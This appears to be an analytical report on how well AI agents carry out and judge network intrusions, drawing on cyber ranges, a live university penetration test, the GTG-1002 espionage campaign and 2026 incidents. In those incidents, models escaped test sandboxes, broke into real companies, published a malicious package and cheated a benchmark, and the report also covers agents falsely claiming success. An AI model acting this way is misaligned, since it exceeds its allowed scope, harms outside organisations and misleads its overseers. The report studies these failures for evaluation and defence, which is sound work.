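A complete run measures the completion rate directly, without multiplying the success rates of separate stages, so it avoids the errors that prepared states and unforeseen routes can cause. Even small errors matter in a 32-step task. If every step were equally difficult, a completion rate of 60% would require 98.4% success at each step, and a rate of 30% would require 96.3%. Stage trials that lowered success at every step by about two percentage points would therefore halve the estimate, from 60% to 30%. At 90% per step, the estimate would be 3.4%.

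One complete run is also enough to show that the model can do the task. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access.

Failed runs reveal much less about an agent's ability than a successful run does. If an agent fails all ten of its runs, a true success rate of up to 26% is still plausible at 95% confidence. More runs would narrow that range, but they cost money. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of the maximum length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, an agent that succeeded in one run in ten would cost an attacker about $850 per success, which is probably far less than 20 hours of an expert's time.

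It is also hard to tell why a run failed. AISI notes that when an agent stalls, its progress curve does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for one step or the ability to keep a long plan going. An agent that wrongly believed it had completed a step could produce the same curve. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the office-network part, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

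Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives a reason to test the whole sequence anyway. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of individual tasks underestimate risk. But a test that hides these failures would seem to overestimate risk, since it would make the agent look more capable than it is.

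### What the announced finish leaves open

The announcement at the end of The Last Ones helps the agent avoid only one of two possible mistakes, copying the wrong data and stopping. In the range, an agent that has not received confirmation knows that it should keep looking, but in a real attack it would leave with the wrong data. The other mistake, failing to realize that it has copied the right database, is less serious because the theft has still succeeded.

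Some of the complete runs may therefore have depended on the agent having evidence that it had not yet finished. McFadyen and colleagues do not report how many did, and they had no comparison results from the range without the announcement.

They did make that comparison for five other tests. Agents could submit answers repeatedly and, depending on the condition, learned either whether each answer was correct or only that the system had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, submitting again raised success by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a computer's command line, the gains were 12.4 and 8.4 points, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

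Hacking is more like the command-line tasks, in which the agent learns a lot from the computer's responses. This is some reason to think agents would still finish the range without the announcement, though perhaps less often. But the comparison probably understates the value of feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. An agent without feedback could replace a right answer with a wrong one and still receive full credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most of the tests.

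The range also removes much of the uncertainty about intermediate steps. Its builders arranged the flaws into a chain that leads to the database, so a solution exists. An agent in a real network has no such guarantee, and repeated failures may mean it should give up.

Uncertainty also hinders agents less because the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. An agent that doubts whether a password is genuine can try it, and try another if it fails. In a defended network, each attempt could expose the intruder. AISI says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to find out.

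## A penetration test on a live network

A penetration test is an attack that an organisation orders against its own systems. The testers look for weaknesses, check whether an intruder could use them, and report what needs repair. They agree in advance which systems they may attack and which actions are off limits. Nobody knows beforehand how many weaknesses there are, so the testers get no signal that they have found the right one or that they have finished.

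In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with ten professionals and several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, which they built for the purpose. The target was the computer science network of a large university, which Jones (2025) identifies as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*.

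### The network and the testers

The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through a private connection. The researchers didn't add or remove any machines, and they gave every tester an ordinary student's login. The university scanned for known flaws every month and had strict rules about installing updates. But its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so a clumsy attempt set a tester back much less than it would a real intruder.

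Each professional received $2,000 and could work for up to ten hours over four days. Most commercial tests take one to two weeks. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours count in the comparison.

ARTEMIS has a supervising model that assigns work to sub-agents, up to eight at once in this test. One version used GPT-5 throughout. A mixed version used five supervising models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The researchers also tried existing agents, running Codex with GPT-5 and CyAgent once with GPT-5 and once with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network.

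The agents were told to find, exploit and record every weakness in the permitted area, so they had to decide when they were done. Codex stopped after 17 minutes, according to Jones, and CyAgent after less than two hours. This fits Wiz and Irregular's suggestion that agents stop too early when they have no flag to look for. ARTEMIS avoids the problem with ordinary software. If the supervisor declares the work finished while time remains, the program summarizes the progress and starts a new session. An attacker could do the same without knowing whether anything had succeeded.

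### How reviewers judged a finding

The research group checked the reports with the university's IT staff and marked each one valid, duplicate or not valid. Lin and colleagues do not say how many people checked each report or how often the checkers agreed.

A valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for "informational" to 8 for "critical", and for the technical difficulty of detecting and exploiting the weakness. Testers who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it didn't earn the exploitation points, and a fifth of that amount was subtracted from their score. For a weakness with a detection difficulty of 2 and an exploitation difficulty of 8, they got 0.4 points for difficulty instead of 10.

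A valid finding is therefore weaker evidence than a captured flag, because the tester may never have broken in. The published scores imply that one professional exploited no more than three of 13 valid findings, and that each version of ARTEMIS left at least two of its valid findings unexploited.

The full list of findings also shows how severe each tester thought a weakness was. The professionals rated 19 of their 69 valid findings as less severe than the reviewers did, and seven as more severe. One professional found a directory that anyone could read, with entries for 27,000 users, and labelled it informational, while the reviewers rated it critical. The two versions of ARTEMIS underrated one of their 15 valid findings and overrated three. Even skilled people can find a real weakness and misjudge its severity, and no flag-based test would reveal that mistake.

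### What the testers found

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Share valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 | 97% | About $60, from average US pay |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% | $18 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% | – |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% | – |

(The study's full list shows only five reports from Codex, four of them valid, which would make its share 80%.)

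The mixed version of ARTEMIS had the second-highest total score, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. But invalid reports scored zero rather than losing points, so false claims didn't affect the ranking. The agents were clearly less accurate than the professionals, with 15 of 22 reports valid across both versions, compared with 69 of 71. The difference in accuracy between the two versions could easily be chance, since the mixed version's nine valid reports out of eleven are compatible with a true share anywhere from 48% to 98%. One of the GPT-5 version's rejected reports was a duplicate, which isn't the same as a false claim. Counting it as valid would raise that version's share of valid reports to 64%.

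The study's abstract mentions both the 82% and the $18 an hour, but they come from different versions of ARTEMIS. Over the ten counted hours, running ARTEMIS cost about $30 per valid finding with GPT-5 and $66 with mixed models. At $60 an hour, the professionals would have cost about $87 per valid finding. These figures leave out the cost of the researcher who watched each agent and the people who checked the reports. If checking took an hour per report at a professional's wage, the GPT-5 version's 11 reports would cost $660 to check, compared with about $180 to produce.

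Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS and CyAgent on Cybench, the collection of hacking tasks with flags. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, the same two agents scored 53.2 and 19.4 points. Each agent ran there only once, and the network differed from Cybench in many ways besides its lack of flags. Still, an evaluator who had looked only at Cybench would have concluded that the choice of agent software hardly mattered.

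### Misread responses

ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a device with the manufacturer's default password. Its evidence was the code "200 OK", which a web server sends when it has handled a request normally. The login had failed, and the server had sent the agent back to the login page, which produced the code when it loaded. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again.

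A professional in the same test got a similarly ambiguous result and handled it better. After trying to send mail through a poorly secured server, the tester noted "Unknown if that delivered or worked for the SMTP relay", then connected to the server by another method and confirmed the weakness.

Before ARTEMIS submits a report, a module checks that the report describes a plausible weakness, falls within the permitted area and is not a duplicate. The module then tries to reproduce the finding, and sends the report back to the supervisor if it can't. Lin and colleagues say this greatly reduces false positives, but they don't say how many reports the module stopped, and they did not run ARTEMIS without it. The seven rejected reports, including the duplicate, presumably all passed through this module.

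Reproducing a result is a poor test if the checker makes the same mistake as the agent. A second failed login would also return "200 OK". It would be better to send a password that is certainly wrong and see whether the response differs. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, argues for leaving such checks to ordinary code. His employer, XBOW, sells a penetration-testing agent. If that agent claims it can send commands to a database, it has to supply one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five, and a program times the replies.

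Code like this can establish what happened, but not always whether it matters. Three of the GPT-5 version's four false claims were about publicly accessible web pages built with a tool called Streamlit. The study does not explain each rejection, but the pages may well have been open on purpose. Dolan-Gavitt describes the same problem with home storage devices whose software deliberately lets users read any file. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications after running an attack for each flaw on a local copy. Human reviewers still found many false positives, and some of the attacks worked only in the test environment.

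### Weaknesses the agents missed

Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS also found the device but reported some minor faults in the web page's settings and moved on. The researchers attribute this to ARTEMIS's difficulty with graphical interfaces.

They then retested this version on four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. They ran five trials of up to two hours on each weakness, with hints ranging from detailed to only the machine's name. ARTEMIS found every weakness at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 trials. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one with only the machine's name. In the failed trials it had often reported several lesser problems on the same machine, and the researchers think this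 led it to move on.

The researchers conclude that the agent, ARTEMIS, mainly had difficulty spotting weaknesses, not exploiting them. This matters for chained estimates because a stage trial that starts an agent at the right machine and tells it what to achieve resembles the trials with detailed hints, so it leaves out the part ARTEMIS had the most difficulty with. However, with only one trial for each weakness and level of hint, the results aren't enough to estimate how large the error would be.

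### Why the share of valid reports is not a judgement rate

The share of valid reports, here 82%, measures how often a tester's claims are true. It is not a recognition rate, and the remaining 18% is not a false acceptance rate.

Two agents with very different recognition and false acceptance rates could each submit 11 reports, nine of them valid, as the mixed version of ARTEMIS did. One agent might break in 10 times and fail 20 times, then claim nine of the successes and two of the failures. Its recognition rate would be 90% and its false acceptance rate 10%. The other might break in 90 times and fail four times, then also claim nine successes and two failures. Its recognition rate would be 10% and its false acceptance rate 50%.

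To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to check the true result of every attempt, including those the agent never reported, and count the real successes it didn't claim and the failures it correctly rejected. The study gives neither number.

The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but comparing an agent's findings with that list would not give its recognition rate either. The agent may have missed a weakness because it never tried that machine, rather than because it succeeded without noticing.

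As in the earlier example of the company's login page, the share of claims that are true also depends on how often attacks succeed. For an agent with a recognition rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 5%, about 95% of its claims would be true if half its attempts succeeded. If only one attempt in 50 succeeded, the share would fall to 27%. A much larger share of ARTEMIS's claims could therefore be false on a better-defended network, even if its judgement were no worse.

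A cautious tester can also raise the share of true claims by reporting only what is certain. The professionals may have reached 97% partly by leaving out doubtful findings, some of which may have been real.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the ARTEMIS study date from 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat with 2026 models. Companies that sell automated penetration tests may have suitable records. Amazon began offering such a service in March 2026, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

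*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a recognition rate for newer models. The researchers had five models, including GPT-5.5, attack Juice Shop, a practice online shop that is insecure by design. The agents got no flag and had to write a report on what they had verified. The researchers ran 225 pairs of runs, and in one run of each pair, a program between the agent and the website altered certain responses after the website had processed the attack.

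In one task, the weakness was that the website's login token, the text that identifies a user after login, contained a scrambled copy of the user's password. The program removed this copy from the first token but not from later ones. The agent obtained an intact token in 45 of the 75 altered runs and reported the weakness with proper support in 44 of those, a recognition rate of 98%. The weakness was easy to recognize, however, because the agents' instructions told them to decode login tokens and look for sensitive contents.

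The other extreme was a task in which the agent could log in by typing a database command into the email field. The command worked, but in the altered runs the agent saw the message "Invalid email or password". The share of runs that ended in a properly supported report fell from 44% to zero, even though the instructions had warned the agents that the website's responses might be deceptive. The agents typically took 14 more actions than in the unaltered runs, many of them repeats, and in 19 of the 75 runs they tried a different approach. Writing the same command in a different encoding would have revealed that it worked. Doubling the time limit in a further 18 pairs did not help.

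How often an agent recognizes that its attack succeeded therefore depends on the target as well as the model. The rate of zero is an extreme case, because a defender who can identify an attack well enough to disguise its success could usually block it. But some attacks on ordinary systems also succeed without a visible sign, and an agent would then have to think of another way to check whether the attack had worked.

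## Real intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Spies and criminals also have to work out for themselves whether an attack has succeeded. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the main account of the campaign, names the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

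The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included searching networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data.

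### False claims of success

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. In November 2025, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Someone can catch a false claim about a password by trying to log in. It is harder to notice that supposedly secret documents are public, because they may be genuine and may have come from the target's network. Nothing on that network shows that anyone could also have downloaded them from a website, so the checker has to know that already or look elsewhere.

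Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude made either mistake. Most of the attacks failed, so even a modest false acceptance rate could have produced as many false claims as true ones.

It is also unclear why Claude reported bad credentials, since Anthropic says Claude tested stolen credentials itself and worked out which services each one opened. Claude may have reported some before testing them, misread a service's response (as ARTEMIS did with "200 OK"), or invented a test result. A program that tried each credential and recorded the result would catch all three mistakes, if it read the responses correctly.

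### Where confirmation came from

Some of the operators' evidence came from the targets. When Claude tested a weakness, it could make the target's system send a message, or callback, to a server that the attackers controlled. A callback showed that the attack had had some effect. It is much like a flag, because it arrives quickly and an agent can't invent one if a separate program keeps the record. Credential tests produced results similarly quickly.

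Human operators reviewed Claude's results and approved some of its actions. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack before Claude carried it out. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding which data to take. The operators also had to approve the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines.

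Anthropic estimated that each campaign involved perhaps four to six critical decisions, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). If each took 20 minutes, the longest time in the two examples, a campaign would need at most two hours of review.

Attackers can therefore make up for some of the missing feedback by writing programs to confirm steps that have a visible result and having a person look at the evidence for other steps. How much these checks raise the chance of completing the whole attack depends on how often the agent would otherwise misjudge a step.

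The operators also placed their reviews between stages, where an evaluator checks the agent's work in a stage trial. A chained estimate is therefore less unrealistic for an attack organised like this one than for an agent working alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the evaluator knows the right answer, while the operator has to judge from the evidence.

Claude also kept files on the services it discovered, the credentials it collected and the progress of each attack, so the operators could resume after an interruption. A failed attempt therefore did not have to erase earlier progress. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues showed, a record of failed tests rules out far fewer attempts by an attacker who can keep progress.

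### What the checks could not confirm

A callback shows that some machine responded, and a successful login shows that a password works. A decoy would pass both tests because it is built to convince intruders that it is real. A reviewer might notice artificial-looking data, but a well-made decoy would be hard to identify in 20 minutes.

The value of stolen data is hard to confirm for a different reason. Claude sorted the data by likely intelligence value and wrote a summary, which the person then reviewed. Anyone relying on the summary would have trouble noticing if Claude had left out a valuable file. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams may have learned what the access was worth, but probably too late to help Claude during the original attack.

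The operators also could not tell from these checks that they were being watched. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days investigating its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. During that time, a callback or a working password would have looked the same as it did before the investigation.

### Doubts about the account

Several outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Ars Technica quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do. The article notes that few of the attacks succeeded, and raises the question of whether more traditional methods would have worked better. Nobody has published a comparison that could answer this, and most of the attacks may have failed because the targets were difficult.

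Other critics focused on the lack of evidence. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had not published the digital traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. The article also quotes another researcher calling the announcement a "marketing stunt". The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* notes that Anthropic did not explain why it linked the group to Beijing.

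Tentler's objection is somewhat weaker now, because models have since completed AISI's 32-step network attack without human help. That makes the claimed autonomy more plausible, but it can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

A more lasting problem is that Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. It based the figure of 80 to 90% on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. If the operators spent days checking stolen data with other tools, the estimate would not include that work. The review times of a few minutes may also be underestimates.

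The admission about false claims seems more reliable than the autonomy figure, because it weakens Anthropic's headline claim. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* also describes operators who routinely checked the model's output and kept control of targeting, verification and important decisions. But Irregular gives no sign of having investigated the campaign, so its account is weak corroboration.

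### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests, with nobody validating the results while the tests ran. OpenAI was the first to disclose a case, in July. According to Fortune (2026), two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. These models seem to have been seeking the test's success signal itself.

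Anthropic then searched its own records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A further assessment in September added a fourth incident. All four occurred in tests built by Irregular, which also built the web challenges described earlier. The agents were instructed to find a flag in a fictional company's systems and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

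| Model | What happened to the original task | What the agent did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | The agent accidentally made its target unreachable | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1,800 actions against the target produced no flag | Downloaded and altered user records at a company with almost the same name as the fictional one | The company's server stopped responding |
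| Claude Mythos 5 | The agent's plan required the target to install a software package | Published a malicious package, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems near the target | The agent recognized a real company and stopped |

(The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four similar runs against the same company. The table describes the most aggressive one.)

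Anthropic says the agents never stopped trying to solve the exercises. None of the runs in the table ended with the agent capturing the flag, so the agents failed the exercises even though their intrusions succeeded.

The missing flag probably helped keep the agents working, as Wiz Research and Irregular suggested it would. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, far longer than Codex's attempt on the university network, although the models and instructions were different. The lack of a way to quit also mattered. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the evaluators had misconfigured the abort command. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to give up, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its target was down.

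Outside the test environment, a flag could also become hard to recognize. Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in the fictional company's chat application. In the real company's records, it found 433 users and tried to work out which one was the flag, but it had no reliable way to tell because the flag was supposed to be an ordinary name. The database also contained accounts with names that referred to hacking competitions. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there, but they could easily have looked like evidence that the company was part of the exercise.

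Mythos 5 received an accurate signal that its attack had worked, but the signal came from machines that were not its target. Fifteen machines installed its package and ran the code. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One machine leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter the security company's database.

### Misjudging what kind of system it was

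The agents also had to judge whether the systems they had entered were real. Recognizing a decoy is a similar problem, but here the danger was mistaking a real system for a fake one. Mythos 5 made this mistake repeatedly. At one point it correctly reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the agent clearly drew that conclusion at only 1% of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, although they cover only the period when it was actively considering the question.

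Some of this difference is understandable, because the agents had been told they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic mostly attributed the attacks to this false belief. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. When its researchers strengthened the evidence that the system was real at two points in the Mythos 5 run, the model more often acknowledged that it might be real, but kept attacking at about the same rate. An unambiguous statement that the model had reached the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

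A similar bias could make a criminal's agent slow to accept that it was in a decoy, because that would mean giving up its apparent success. None of these incidents tested that possibility, and an agent warned about decoys in its instructions might behave differently. The incidents suggest that an agent can fail to recognize its situation even when the same model interprets the evidence correctly out of context. Experiments on how agents judge their own results measure related mistakes more directly.

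### Meta and Google

Meta and Google have disclosed less. In August, Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as brief and vague, but explains that the model had instructions to hack test targets and hacked a real company instead.

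Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during another test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026) attributes the break-ins to confusion over internet domains. In both AI companies' cases, the agents were apparently pursuing the test's goal, but without published transcripts it is hard to tell how they judged their progress.

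### What the 2026 incidents changed

These agents still made unreliable claims of success, but that did not prevent them from breaking into real systems. An agent can enter a poorly protected system without knowing whose it is or whether it contains anything useful. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the agents used basic techniques, and the two affected organisations that the company had reached by July had not noticed anything. The incidents provide little evidence about how agents would do against careful defenders, but they do show that the need for human checks in the 2025 campaign doesn't mean agents can't break into systems unsupervised.

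The agents also caused damage when they didn't achieve their goals. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account while looking for a flag that wasn't there. In an inability argument based only on an agent's end-to-end success rate, that run would count as a failure and the harm would be missed. The harm might be greater when success is impossible, because the agent keeps looking for other routes.

Anthropic now has a simulated test of this situation, in which the agent can find the flag only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment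 was simulated.

### Evidence from attackers in 2026

Threat reports from 2026 offer some evidence on whether false claims still hamper attackers, but they apparently give no rate. Anthropic reviewed 13,873 observations of malicious activity and found that the most dangerous actors stood out by letting agents coordinate attacks and make decisions without human help. This suggests that some attackers trust the agents' results enough to act on them, or have automated the checks.

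The most detailed evidence comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, which in August 2026 described logs that attackers had left on their machines. Two operators had given their AI assistants standing instructions to verify stolen credentials, and one also required a record of those that failed. Another operator used an assistant to run a bulk-email system. When the assistant reported that all 2,050 messages had been delivered, he found this implausible and made it look for the error. He often had to do this, and the assistant spent much of its time fixing problems it had caused.

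The logs also include an assistant that correctly judged that its attack on a server had failed. The attack seemed to crash the server repeatedly, which an overconfident agent might have reported as success. But the assistant was also waiting for the server to connect back to it, and when no connection came, it recorded the attack as a failure.

At least one group had a toolkit, Hephaestus, that could run an attack from the first search to lasting access without human action. Cisco Talos concludes that the group broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, but doesn't say how many false successes the toolkit recorded. The sample also leaves out attackers who cleaned up their logs, and they may well be more careful about checking results too.

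False claims of success probably hurt unskilled users the most. Cisco Talos repeatedly found people with little hacking experience asking an AI model to find flaws and write reports that they could submit for a reward. It expects many of these reports to have little value and their senders to be unable to answer questions about them. Someone who relies on the model for the entire attack may also have to rely on it to judge whether the attack worked, whereas a skilled operator can recognize a suspicious result or build a test for it.

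## Experiments in which agents judge their own results

Investigators of a real intrusion rarely learn which of an agent's claims were true. In an experiment, researchers can record what an agent believes about its work and compare that with the correct answer. Most of these experiments involve programming, because researchers can use a test suite to check whether the agent was right.

### Confident reviews of failed patches

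Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks by writing patches, or sets of changes to the code. A second agent running the same model then read the task and the patch and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The second agent could search the code and its history but could not run the program or the tests.

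The researchers also tried a fault-finding review, in which they prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table compares the two. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, fault-finding review | Ranking score, ordinary review | Ranking score, fault-finding review |
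|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

In the ordinary review, every model's average estimate was more than twice its actual success rate. Reviewers were also much more likely to be confident in a failed patch than to doubt a working one. Across all the methods the researchers tried, they gave 62% of failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, but gave only 11% of working patches a chance below 30%.

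A threshold can turn the reviewers' estimates into yes-or-no verdicts. If a user accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70%, the ordinary review would have a false acceptance rate of 72% across the three models. Kaddour and colleagues don't give the recognition rate at that threshold, but it is probably similar, because the estimates for working and failed patches overlap almost completely. If it were also 72%, 28% of the accepted patches would work, the same share as among all the patches, so the user would have learned nothing from the review.

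### Overconfidence and discrimination

A reviewer can be overconfident on average and still be useful. Suppose that 35% of patches work and one reviewer gives every patch a 73% chance of working, which provides no basis for choosing between them. A second reviewer gives 95% to each patch that works and 61% to each one that fails, which also averages about 73%. Both overestimate the success rate by about 38 points, but a user who accepts only the patches that the second reviewer rates above 80% will get all the working ones and none of the failures.

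Subtracting 38 points from every estimate would make both reviewers right on average, but the uniform reviewer still could not tell successes from failures. Ranking scores measure this ability. The scores for the ordinary reviews are close to 0.5, which suggests that the reviewers were more like the uniform one. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because Gemini had only 22 successes and Claude 27. The intervals include 0.5, but GPT's extends to 0.70, which would be a modest but useful ability.

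The same experiment shows that an agent can stop being overconfident on average without getting better at telling its successes from its failures. The researchers also collected estimates while the agents were still working, and Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, below its actual success rate. Its ranking score also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude's confidence fell in both failed and successful attempts, and slightly more in the successful ones. An intruder's agent that did the same might abandon an attack that was about to work.

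People can correct average overconfidence if they have a record of past estimates and outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT's ordinary reviews, the typical gap between estimated and actual success fell from 42 points to 1. The correction does not improve the ranking of the patches, and an attacker may not have the known outcomes it requires.

Other agents are better at telling their successes from their failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of when agents should ask for clarification, tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave estimates above the actual success rate, but the estimates were still useful for ranking attempts.

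### What a search for faults changed

One task in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment was to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results. The patch, which failed, added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked right and gave it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that another function would drop the new field before it reached the user, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

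Across the three models, fault-finding reduced the share of failed patches given estimates of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. Some of that drop came from lower confidence in all patches. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for working ones, so it became less confident without getting better at telling them apart. Gemini's fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Those differences suggest that Gemini and Claude did get better at telling them apart, but there were so few working patches that the differences could be due to chance.

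A fault-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one, so an attacker could easily afford it. But at a fixed threshold, it would also reject more of the attempts that worked.

The patches may have misled the ordinary reviewers. All three models had slightly higher ranking scores when they estimated the chance of success before anyone had written a patch. In a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The confidence intervals overlap too much to establish that this happens generally, but these results are a reason to be cautious about treating an agent's own account of an attack as evidence that it worked.

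### The same judge with and without the evidence

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could in principle have found the faults by reading the code. Park and Choi tested what happens when the judge can't find the answer in anything it reads, in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026). Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A separate program, which the agent could not access, simulated the visitors and counted the sign-ups. After each change, a judge decided whether to keep it.

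The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of its changes failed to increase sign-ups. The researchers tried accepting every claim, using a stronger model as judge, and consulting the simulated visitors. The stronger model received the changed files and the history of its own verdicts, with instructions to reject changes by default. In 18 rounds, it accepted five of the eight changes that helped (a recognition rate of 63%) and four of the ten that did not (a false acceptance rate of 40%).

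The mistakes were reasonable. In one round, the agent added a short endorsement above the sign-up button. The judge approved the change because it seemed unlikely to get in anyone's way, but sign-ups fell by ten. The judge could see the page's length but not how the simulated visitors would react to it.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task with a visible definition of success. The page had to meet five written requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. The judge made no mistakes. The agent that accepted its own claims still accepted useless changes in half of its rounds, even though it could have checked the list.

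This suggests that a stronger model or a stricter prompt can only partly make up for missing evidence. The experiment is very small, though, with three repetitions of six rounds for each arrangement. The simulated visitors also followed a formula that nobody could have guessed from the page, whereas real customers or stolen documents would offer more clues.

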